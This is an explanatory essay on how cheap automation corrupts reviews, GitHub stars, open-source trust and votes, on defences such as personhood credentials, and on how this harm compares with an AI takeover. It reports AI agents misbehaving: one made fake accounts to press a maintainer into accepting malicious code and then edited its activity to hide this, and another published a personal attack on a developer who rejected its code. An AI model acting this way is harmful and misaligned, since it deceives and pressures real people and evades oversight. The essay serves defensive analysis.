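A language model could write a convincing restaurant review before any could write a decent essay. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews. It learned to predict the next character of a review from the characters before it, and training took about three days on one graphics card. A second program then swapped food words to suit the restaurant, so a review of a Japanese restaurant could become one of an Italian restaurant.

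Yao and colleagues showed paid readers sets of 20 reviews, up to five of which came from the network, and asked them to mark the fakes. At the network's best setting, readers caught only 16% of its reviews, and about six in ten of the reviews they marked were ones Yelp had accepted as real. Readers tended to notice repetition more than spelling mistakes. In a second survey, readers rated the usefulness of reviews they believed were real. The network's reviews averaged 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for the real ones.

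This network is one of the clearest examples of narrow automation among the tools described so far. It couldn't answer a question or write about anything except restaurants. It replaced human writers who, according to earlier research, charged between $1 and $10 per Yelp review. Yao and colleagues found twenty advertisements on a forum, where the average price was $19.60 per review. At that price, 10,000 reviews would cost $196,000.

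But the price may have covered more than writing. The experiment tested only the text, and Yelp can also look at a reviewer's history, internet address and timing. Software has an advantage in timing because it can spread reviews over months, while hired writers tend to deliver theirs in a burst.

Yao and colleagues also proposed a defence, a classifier that detected machine-written reviews by their slightly unusual proportions of different characters. These appeared because the network that wrote the reviews was too small to reproduce all the patterns in human writing. They expected that avoiding this would take a much larger network than most attackers could afford, but attackers in 2026 can rent far larger models for very little. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found that people told real product reviews from machine-written ones with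 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and that language models did no better.

### What sellers actually pay for

Much of the trade in fake reviews on Amazon has involved real customers. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), the economists Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and then got a refund from the seller, sometimes with a small commission. Amazon deleted many of these reviews, but typically more than three months later.

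The purchased reviews raised the products' ratings and sales for a while. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that many of the products were poor and that they disappointed the customers who believed the reviews.

A language model saves these sellers almost nothing, because their recruits already write the reviews for free. Most of the cost is the product, which the seller gives away so that the review comes from a genuine purchase. If each product costs $9 to make and deliver, 500 reviews cost the seller $4,500 in products, whether people or AI write them. AI makes a bigger difference on sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase.

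Fake reviews were common before language models spread. Research published by the British government in April 2023 estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three popular product categories on shopping sites were fake, and ChatGPT was too new at the time to account for many of them.

Newer estimates of AI-written reviews are less reliable, and many come from companies that sell detectors. One such company, Pangram Labs, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about 3% of nearly 30,000 prominent Amazon reviews. At that rate, even if a detector caught every AI-written review and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, about a quarter of the reviews it flagged would not be AI-written. AI-written reviews may also be honest, and refunded customers can write dishonest reviews without AI.

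### Six million suspicious stars

GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source software, lets users star projects, and many developers treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Giving a star takes one click and no writing. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30-day periods. Sellers of stars can disguise the accounts, but they still have to deliver the stars on time.

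The search found about six million suspected fake stars. In 18,617 projects, these made up most of the stars in at least one month and more than a tenth overall. About 301,000 accounts took part in these campaigns. At the peak in July 2024, nearly 17% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had such a campaign.

The method couldn't prove that any particular star was fake, but by January 2025, 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. It also flagged 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already identified.

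Most of the projects seem to have been traps, named to look like pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. About 84% were active for less than ten days, which can be long enough if the false reputation only has to persuade someone to download a program.

Fake stars did much less for projects that wanted lasting popularity. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with about 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer from then on. The association for real stars was about five times as large and didn't turn negative. These are only correlations, and developers who buy stars may also neglect their projects. Still, only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in the archived lists of trending projects that He and colleagues checked. The attackers didn't need AI, since simple bots or people paid to click were enough.

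### Two years of good behaviour

An attacker who wants to put malicious code into widely used software needs a different kind of reputation. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, an unpaid developer, maintained the tools alone. In 2022, several people nobody seemed to know complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan's contributions were useful, and Collin gradually gave the account more authority, including the right to publish new versions.

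In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many of the affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the code had reached only some early or experimental releases of Linux.

Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan, and there is no sign that they used AI. The work was slow and skilled. If it took ten hours a week for two years, that is 1,040 hours for one project. Doing the same in 50 projects would take 52,000 hours, or about 26 years of full-time work. An AI agent that can write acceptable code could do much of this work in all 50 projects at once, though building a comparable record would still take two years.

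Something like the first stage of this has already happened, though with no known malicious purpose. In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database program called PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun", which described itself as an autonomous AI agent with at least six accepted contributions to another project. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the agent also advertised paid services. Its contributions were harmless and had passed human review. Socket, the security company where Lawson works, warned that this "reputation farming" could prepare the way for attacks like the one on xz. Socket has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells protection against such attacks, but the accepted code shows that an agent can start to build a track record.

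In July 2026, an agent behaved more aggressively during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

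The agent was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and that newer models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the situation.

Both attackers used false supporters to put pressure on a maintainer. The agent may have failed because it had only a few days and no track record, whereas Jia Tan had spent years becoming useful, but two cases are too few to establish this. The agent's attack also required planning, persistence and coding ability, so it is evidence about general-purpose AI rather than narrow automation.

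Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious versions of xz came from Jia Tan, an account the project already trusted. Stricter rules for outsiders reduce the flood of poor contributions but wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan at that stage. Chiang argues that projects need more code reviewers and tighter control over what trusted accounts may do.

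### An attack on a named developer

AI agents can also damage a real person's reputation. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a graph-drawing tool with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, he rejected a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires contributions to involve a human who understands the code. An 1,100-word attack accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" then appeared on the agent's website, as The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts.

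The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator said most instructions to the agent had been very short, such as "respond how you want". A file describing the agent's personality included an instruction not to back down if it was right. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had acted alone at 75%, the chance that the operator had directed it at 20%, and the chance that a person had only pretended to be an AI at 5%. The agent's activity record shows 59 hours of almost continuous work, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This supports the explanation that the agent acted alone but doesn't rule out a message from the operator.

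404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical about such agents, noting that people had written much of the supposedly independent AI activity on Moltbook. It may matter little to the victim whether a person directed the attack. A model that can write a personal attack unprompted can also write one on request, so a person with a grudge could use it to produce a thousand.

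The technology site Ars Technica then published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, which one of its reporters had obtained from an AI tool. The site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh contrasts the two cases on The Shamblog. Ars Technica had a reputation to protect, so public criticism led it to correct the record, whereas an agent's operator can delete the agent and start another. Friedman and Resnick studied this situation, in which participants can change their names freely. Shambaugh replied publicly within a day and believes the reply worked, but had unusual technical knowledge and the time to use it.

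### Fines for fake reviews

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and using threats to suppress criticism. The maximum fine for knowingly breaking the rule was initially $51,744 per violation, and it rises with inflation. If a court treated each fake review as a violation, a one-in-1,000 chance of the maximum fine would add about $52 to the expected cost of each review, more than twice the price of the Yelp reviews on the forum.

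Such a fine can deter a business with an address and a bank account in the United States, but it does little to deter an anonymous seller abroad who can return under a new name. Enforcement also seems to have been cautious so far. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

The FTC has found it harder to decide what to do about tools that generate reviews. In 2024 it obtained an order banning the maker of an AI writing service from offering a feature for generating reviews. It cancelled the order a year later, as part of a federal policy of removing obstacles to AI. Such a ban would have had a limited effect anyway, because any general-purpose chatbot can write a review.

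British law puts more responsibility on the websites. Since April 2025, sites that publish reviews have had to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones, and the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The regulator doesn't have to find each anonymous seller, since the website is much easier to identify.

### If buyers stop believing the stars

Fake reviews do more damage when buyers rely on ratings, and the Amazon study suggests that they did, since bought reviews increased sales. Earlier research cited by Yao and colleagues found that one extra star on Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. Both results predate the spread of language models, and buyers may have become more suspicious since then. The GitHub results offer some support for this, because fake stars stopped attracting real ones after two months, but users may instead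 have looked at the projects and found nothing useful.

When buyers suspect that ratings are fake, they lose less money to dishonest sellers, but honest sellers suffer too. Suppose a good lamp is worth $30 to a buyer and a bad one $10. If every seller with a five-star rating sold good lamps, buyers would pay up to $30. If 40% of those sellers had bought their ratings and sold bad lamps, a buyer who knew this would pay only $22, the average value. A dishonest seller could then overcharge by $12 instead of $20, so fake reviews would be worth less. But an honest seller who needed $25 to cover costs would have to leave the market, and the remaining sellers would be worse on average.

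Well-known brands would suffer least, because buyers have other reasons to trust them. New sellers have little besides their ratings to earn trust, so they would have to sell at a loss for a while or pay for advertising. Both are forms of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's game.

Open-source projects are already asking more of newcomers. Chiang reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has stopped paying people who report security flaws, and that GitHub now lets projects accept proposed changes only from existing collaborators. These measures save maintainers from reading a great deal of machine-written junk, but they also make it harder for an unknown programmer to make a first contribution, which is how many maintainers started.

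## Defences that do not depend on effort

Open-source projects are wary of new accounts partly because each one may belong to someone they have already banned. They would have less to fear if each person could have only one account. Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to one unique human, ideally without revealing which one. An attacker who wanted 10,000 accounts would then need 10,000 people, however much of the work software could do. The other main defences that could replace tedium are fees, signed photographs, SIM registration and enforced waiting.

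### Counting people without naming them

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for a system that issues such credentials. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to trace how that person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records. The method builds on work that the cryptographer David Chaum began in the 1980s, which Matthew Green explains in *Anonymous credentials* (2026).

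1. The issuer checks that Rosa is a real person who hasn't already had a credential from it. It may look at her passport and record the number.
2. Rosa's phone picks a long random number and keeps it secret. The issuer signs this number digitally without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature. This is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.
3. When Rosa joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the forum that she has a secret number signed by the issuer, but reveals neither the number nor the signature.
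4. The phone also scrambles the secret number together with the forum's name to produce a tag, such as 7F3A, and proves that it did so correctly. The forum stores the tag.

If Rosa tries to open a second account, her phone can only produce 7F3A again, so the forum rejects it. The forum can also use the tag to make a ban last. On a dating site, her tag might be C21E. Neither the two sites nor the issuer can tell that both tags came from the same phone.

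Sites can also allow more than one use. In a version Green describes, the phone adds the date and a counter to the mixture, so Rosa can produce, say, 100 different tags a day before one repeats. Yun and Wood at Apple have drafted a specification, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (2026), for credentials that can be used a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the uses.

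Green worries most that a thief could copy an anonymous credential endlessly and a website couldn't tell the copies apart. Some designs lock the secret number in a phone's security chip, but the chips in cheap phones can be poor, and one weak model may be enough for an attacker. Allowing each credential only one tag per site limits the damage, because a thousand copies of Rosa's credential still produce only one forum account, although Rosa can't join if the thief registers first.

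Replacing a lost credential is also awkward. If the issuer kept no record of which credential was Rosa's, it doesn't know which one to cancel. If it replaces credentials too readily, one person can collect several. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so a lost credential soon stops working. Each renewal would have to keep the old secret number, or Rosa would get a new tag and could open another account.

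Adler and colleagues based their proposal on two things AI couldn't do in 2024: appear in person and break strong cryptography. Cryptography depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard, so an issuer also needs to be able to replace its signature scheme quickly.

### Passports, irises and meetings

None of this mathematics can tell the issuer whether Rosa has enrolled before. For that, the issuer needs documents, her body or other people.

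Many passports contain a chip with data that the government has digitally signed. An issuer that reads the chip doesn't have to judge a photo of the document, a task at which many of the commercial checkers described earlier failed. British Columbia already issues a similar credential. However, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. A government could also refuse credentials to its opponents or create extra ones for its own use.

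The largest private scheme is World ID, which identifies people by their irises. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. A device called an Orb photographs each new user's eyes so that the system can check whether that person has enrolled before. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the video-call service Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital, adopted World ID to keep out bots and deepfakes. Bain Capital is also one of World's investors, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*.

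By July 2026, Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, or about 0.2% of the world's population. The source for this figure is a press release carried by AAP (2026) and issued by a company that held about $109 million of World's cryptocurrency. The release also reports more than 475 million uses of World ID, or about 26 per verified person in three years. Biometric Update's figure of 450 million users is probably a count of uses, not people. The site also reports that World has struggled to show it can earn money and laid off staff in 2026. World's app is now available in more than 150 countries, but users still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

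Checking for duplicates also gets harder as a register grows. Suppose a system confuses two people's irises once in 10 billion comparisons. It would wrongly reject about one newcomer in 550 with 18 million people enrolled, and more than half of newcomers with eight billion enrolled.

Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects its data. Fortune (2025) lists bans in Spain and Hong Kong and investigations in Germany and Argentina. The company replied that it stores no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the user's phone. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator ordered World to stop, ruling that its offer of money for scans made people's consent invalid. A month later, Thailand ordered World to delete data from 1.2 million people. Unlinkable tags protect people only after enrolment, so they don't address these objections.

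Like World, the private digital identity scheme Yoti is in trouble. Spain's regulator fined the company €950,000 over its use of biometrics, and Yoti planned to halt its app there on 10 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). An appeal could bring the app back.

Other schemes need neither documents nor scanners. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in many places at the same time and each receives one token. Nobody can be in two places at once, which solves the timing problem that Douceur identified in 2002. But everyone has to turn up, and each group has to trust the others not to hand out extra tokens.

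Members can also vouch for each other. Vouching works well to show that someone exists, but a person with separate circles of friends may get a credential through each. These schemes have stayed small. Proof of Humanity, one of the better known, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

### Renting a real person

A real person can sell or lend a valid credential, whoever issued it. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people use their credentials to open accounts and then hand the accounts over to bots. Workers who solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each already offer a similar service.

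Suppose a city lets residents choose between two building projects in an online vote. One project would earn a builder $200,000, but it is 1,000 votes behind. The builder needs 1,001 extra votes, so each is worth almost $200.

| How the builder gets each vote | Price per vote | Total | Left from $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account verified by phone | $0.10 | $100 | $199,900 |
| Credential rented cheaply | $20 | $20,020 | $179,980 |
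| Credential rented at a high price | $200 | $200,200 | −$200 |

Requiring a credential could make the attack 200 times more expensive and still leave it very profitable. The gambler who wanted to rig the chatbot ranking had less to gain. That attack required renting 450 accounts for a possible profit of $6,700 before expenses, so it would be unprofitable if credentials cost more than about $15 each.

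Adler and colleagues expect credentials to be expensive because each person has only one and won't want to lose it. I expect that to hold for sites the owner uses. But because each site gets its own tag, someone who never votes on chatbots can rent out their credential for use on a chatbot-voting site and lose nothing elsewhere, even if that site bans the tag. The price could then fall to whatever a poor person will accept for a few minutes' work.

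Renting credentials brings back the potential witnesses that automation removed. If each of the 1,001 residents has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting the builder, the chance that nobody does is 37%. If each has a one-in-100 chance, that figure falls to about 0.004%. A middleman could reduce the builder's risk of being reported by renting the credentials without saying what they are for.

One remedy is to check the holder's body each time a credential is used. During the COVID pandemic, staff at some venues compared visitors with the photo on their identity card, then compared the card with a digital certificate, as Hesse, Singh and Sorniotti describe in *How to Bind Anonymous Credentials to Humans*. This makes lending a credential difficult, but it also tells the staff who each visitor is. On Zoom, World's users look into their phone's camera, and an app compares their face with their Orb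 record. This also makes lending harder, but an attacker might try to fool the app with injected video, as with other remote face checks. The owner could also pass the check and then let someone else take over.

A credential therefore shows that a person enrolled, but not that a person is typing. Adler and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could use a credential to show that a real person stands behind it, and a site could suspend that person if the agent misbehaved. Counting agents is harder. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent has no body to scan and that copying one costs almost nothing. It mentions the option of requiring each agent's operator to put down a deposit.

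### Fees and deposits

A payment shows only that someone had the money. A fee can deter attacks that earn little per account, such as junk comments, but $5 wouldn't stop the builder. It is also harder on honest people who earn less. Five dollars is ten minutes' pay for someone who earns $30 an hour, but two and a half hours' pay for someone who earns $2. Adler and colleagues object to fees on both grounds. They add that some sites ask for a valid credit card without charging it, but attackers can get round this with virtual card numbers.

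A refundable deposit is easier on honest users than a fee, but attackers also get back the deposits on any accounts the site doesn't catch. In the earlier example, $5 deposits on 10,000 accounts came to $50,000. If the attacker borrows this for a month at 1% interest and the site catches none of the accounts, the attack costs $500. If the site catches a fifth of them and keeps those deposits, the attacker loses another $10,000. How well a deposit deters attackers therefore depends on how many fake accounts the site can find, whereas a $5 fee would cost the attacker $50,000 even if the site found none.

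### What a signed photograph proves

Some cameras and phone apps can sign a photo as they take it. The software computes a short code from the image and signs the code with a secret key. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so anyone can check whether the file has changed since the device signed it. Several companies follow a standard called C2PA, which lets editing software add a record of later changes.

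A valid signature shows where a file came from, not whether it gives a true picture of events. A signed photo of a man posting ten ballots may be genuine, but it doesn't show whether he is committing fraud or posting them lawfully for his family. Someone could also photograph a deepfake on a good screen and get a valid signature. A missing signature proves even less, because most honest photos don't have one. If editors rejected unsigned pictures, they would turn away witnesses with old phones.

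Labels on AI-generated material have similar limits. An attacker can alter the output to damage a hidden watermark, or delete the watermarking step from an open-source model. Adler and colleagues also describe abuse that no label would reveal, such as a network of bots that reposts only what real people have written. Labels also can't identify bots that only vote or click, because those bots produce no photo or text to label.

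Signed media could help more against injected video in remote identity checks. The service could verify that the video came from a real camera, but it would still have to check what was in front of the lens.

### Registering every SIM card

Some governments require identification from everyone who buys a SIM card. This makes a phone number a rough substitute for a person and helps explain why fake accounts cost more in Japan and Australia. But one customer can often register several numbers, and a criminal can pay others to register more. One country's law also does little to stop an attacker who can use foreign numbers.

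The burden on honest users is heavy. People without identity documents may lose access to a phone, and everyone else loses the ability to get an anonymous number. Websites can also use a person's phone number to track them across services. A personhood credential prevents this tracking by giving each site a different tag.

### Making everyone wait

A delay is a weak defence if newcomers only have to wait, because waiting proves nothing about them. If a site makes new accounts wait 30 days before they can vote, an attacker can open 10,000 accounts on the same day and vote with all of them 30 days later. Adler and colleagues expect AI agents to be better than people at waiting and at running many attacks at once. A 30-second pause before each comment would deter a person far more than a program.

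Delays are more useful when someone makes checks in the meantime. A bank that holds a large payment has time to phone the customer. Election officials could hold a change of address for two weeks and send a notice to the voter's old address. In the earlier example, 20,000 false changes got past the officials. If only 5% of those voters replied, the officials would have 1,000 complaints before the changes took effect, while they could still correct the register. But people who really have moved would face an earlier deadline.

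### Who controls the list of people?

The strongest objection to identity checks is that they could end anonymity online. At least a dozen countries and 25 US states have passed laws requiring age checks on some websites. Green fears that carelessly designed systems could produce a "citizen-level transcript of everything you do online". Sites that sell advertising have a financial reason to keep the data, because proof that a visitor is a real person becomes more valuable as bots spread. Even when a system keeps identities secret, people may keep quiet if they don't believe it will.

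Cryptography handles part of this well. With unlinkable tags, the forum can enforce one account per person without learning Rosa's name, and the issuer never finds out that she joined. This is much more private than uploading a passport to every site. But the tags don't hide her internet address, her browser's settings or what she writes. Language models could still identify some people from their posts, as in the forum experiment described earlier.

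Unlinkability also doesn't stop an issuer from refusing someone a credential. A person without one might lose access to essential services or be dismissed as a bot. Sites gain power too, because a ban becomes much harder to escape, even for someone who broke a rule by accident. A dishonest issuer could issue credentials to invented people, and outsiders may struggle to detect this when the system is designed to hide who holds each credential.

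Adler and colleagues propose several competing issuers, outside audits, and limits on the information each issuer keeps. A person who distrusts iris scans could use a passport instead. But someone who enrols with three issuers can open three accounts. If the city in the earlier example accepted all three and most honest residents used only one, the builder would need to rent from only 334 people. Adler and colleagues accept this because three accounts per person do much less harm than 100.

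Two of the lead authors, Adler and Hitzig, were at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded the company behind World ID. The paper discloses this connection and says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system. World made its software open source in April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). This lets experts look for flaws, but most users will still have to take someone's word that the Orb they use runs the published code.

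### Defenders have AI too

Sites can also use AI to look for fakes, which doesn't affect honest users unless the AI makes a mistake. The studies described earlier suggest that detection works best when a site can compare many accounts or read a long history. It also works better when attackers can't practise on the detector, so defenders should probably keep their tests private and change them often.

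There isn't enough evidence to say whether defenders are keeping pace with attackers overall. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring how many accounts on different platforms were run by AI. They recommended independent audits and better data access for researchers. Without these, a site that removes fewer fakes than before could have fewer of them or could be finding them harder to detect.

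False alarms also limit what a site can do with a good detector. Suppose one million of a site's 100 million accounts are fake. A detector that finds 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users will flag 950,000 fakes and 990,000 real people, so banning every flagged account would punish more real people than bots. The site could instead ask only the flagged accounts for a personhood credential. This would spare the other 98 million users the trouble, and the attacker would have to rent 950,000 people to keep its flagged accounts.

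Credentials would also help people whom a detector is bound to misjudge. Adler and colleagues describe a man who can no longer speak fluently and uses AI to talk on the phone in his own voice. Companies that screen out AI voices keep flagging his calls. The detectors correctly identify his voice as artificial, so making them more accurate wouldn't help him, but a credential could show that a real person is calling.

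## Is this harm more plausible than an AI takeover?

A government that pays for paper ballots or personhood credentials can't spend the same money on keeping powerful AI systems under control. One argument for protecting trust systems first is that damage to them is more plausible than an AI takeover, in which one or more general AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Tufekci's claim that cheap, good-enough AI can do great damage long before AGI arrives also supports this priority.

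"More plausible" usually means more likely, but people also use it for harms they expect sooner. A harm can be both more likely and closer, yet matter less because it is mild or easy to undo. Comparing the two harms therefore means asking how likely each is, how soon it could happen, how severe it would be and how hard it would be to undo.

| | Narrow automation against a trust system | Takeover by general AI |
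|---|---|---|
| How likely? | Small cases have already happened | Estimates range from well under 1% to over 50% |
| How soon? | Now | Unknown, but many forecasts expect AI that can do most human work in the 2030s or 2040s |
| How severe? | So far, mostly stolen money, false scores and distorted counts | Loss of human control, perhaps extinction |
| How reversible? | Usually, if someone notices in time and has kept records | Probably not |

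### Counting the assumptions

An attack on a trust system needs software that does one job, a person with a reason to use it, and a procedure that was safe only because the job was tedious. All three exist. In simulations, counting words was enough to recognise a chatbot's answers and rig a ranking. A cloned voice helped criminals defraud an Italian bank. People also have familiar motives for such attacks, such as winning bets or attracting customers.

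An AI takeover requires more than this harm does. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming so powerful, or governments could ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

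Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 20% each, it is 0.16%, and at 90% each, it is 66%. So a long list of assumptions doesn't guarantee a low probability, and someone who thinks each one is nearly certain will still expect catastrophe.

The worst attacks on trust systems also depend on several conditions. To change the winner of a national election, someone has to attempt it, the software has to get past the officials, the margin has to be small enough, and the damage has to go unrepaired until it is too late. With invented chances of 20%, 50%, 5% and 50%, the attack would succeed in one election out of 400. Even with simple tools, such a grave outcome would be unlikely in any one election, but it would become likelier over time because attackers get many chances.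 With 100 national elections a year, those odds would mean one stolen election every four years on average.

The argument that harm from narrow AI is more plausible than a takeover because it requires fewer assumptions is strong for fraud, fake comments and rigged ratings. It is much weaker for the collapse of elections or of public trust in general, and only harms on that scale would be nearly as severe as a takeover.

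### Why the deepfake disaster hasn't come

Forecasts of harm from narrow AI have often been wrong. AI did much less damage to the American elections of 2024 and 2026 than many experts had feared. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) treats disinformation as one possible cause of a future catastrophe, but accepts that such campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. The limited damage needs explaining if the tools are cheap and people have reasons to use them.

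One explanation is that making a fake was already easier than getting people to see and believe it. People have spread edited photos and false captions for decades, and a more realistic picture may add little. The person who posts it still has to reach millions of people, many of whom have learned to doubt sensational clips. If so, the work of making fakes wasn't protecting elections before AI automated it.

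Another possibility is that attackers are saving their best fakes for a critical moment. But many unconnected people would all have to be holding back at once, and would have to have done so through several important elections already. Attacks that worked and went unnoticed are harder to rule out, but a lack of evidence is a poor reason to believe they happened.

The poor record of these predictions mainly concerns persuasion. When an attack only had to add entries to a count, the harm often happened as predicted, as with the 18 million fake comments on net neutrality. A deepfake must change someone's mind to affect an election, whereas a fake comment adds to the total as soon as the website accepts it. Sceptics of deepfakes therefore have a good case against predictions of mass deception, but a weaker one against the claim that software can corrupt a poorly protected count.

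Nobody can check predictions of an AI takeover against a similar record. No takeover has happened, but no AI system has been capable of one either, so we can infer little from this about what would happen if such a system existed.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About half of them rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion ranked second, at 79%.

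On another question, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean answer as 16.2%, which is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures.

The 86% is a share of researchers and the 5% is a probability, so comparing them would be a mistake. A researcher could reasonably be extremely concerned about both deepfakes and extinction while believing that deepfakes are almost certain to cause harm and that extinction is 5% likely. Grace and colleagues point out that their question about concern can't separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be.

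Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

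Among 3,718 answers, the most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk made up 3.4%, and alignment and control 4.0%. One researcher was less worried about rogue superintelligence than about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit".

This survey shows what researchers think of first, which helps in judging whether the public debate reflects their views. It doesn't contradict the 5% estimate. Someone can believe that extinction has a 5% chance and still name misinformation as their main worry because they see it every day. The response rate was only 7.6%, and O'Donovan and colleagues expected people interested in such questions to be more likely to reply.

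Estimates of catastrophe vary widely between groups. The first two rows below come from a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise. The last row comes from the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, in which the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed its participants. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
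|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI, with no date | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The questions differ, so disagreement explains only part of the gap. Some of the safety leaders gave extinction itself a much lower probability than disempowerment. The answers also depend on who takes part, since people who attend a meeting on existential risk have usually already decided that the risk is serious, as the organisers acknowledged. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%.

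Selection can also lower the estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be underrating a danger they haven't studied, or they may have looked at the arguments briefly, found them unconvincing and stopped reading.

The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of respondents. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey about human extinction by 2100. When respondents gave a percentage, the median was 5%. When respondents gave odds of one in some number, and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People have little feel for very small probabilities, and the 5% may partly reflect how they fill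 in a box marked "percent".

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts were accurate for most benchmarks related to AI research. That gives some reason to trust their view of how fast AI improves, but it doesn't test their beliefs about what a very capable system would do.

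None of these surveys included a question on how likely narrow automation is to change the result of a national election. They show that researchers worry about manipulation, but they don't show that researchers consider such a disaster more likely than an AI takeover.

### A likely harm against an extreme one

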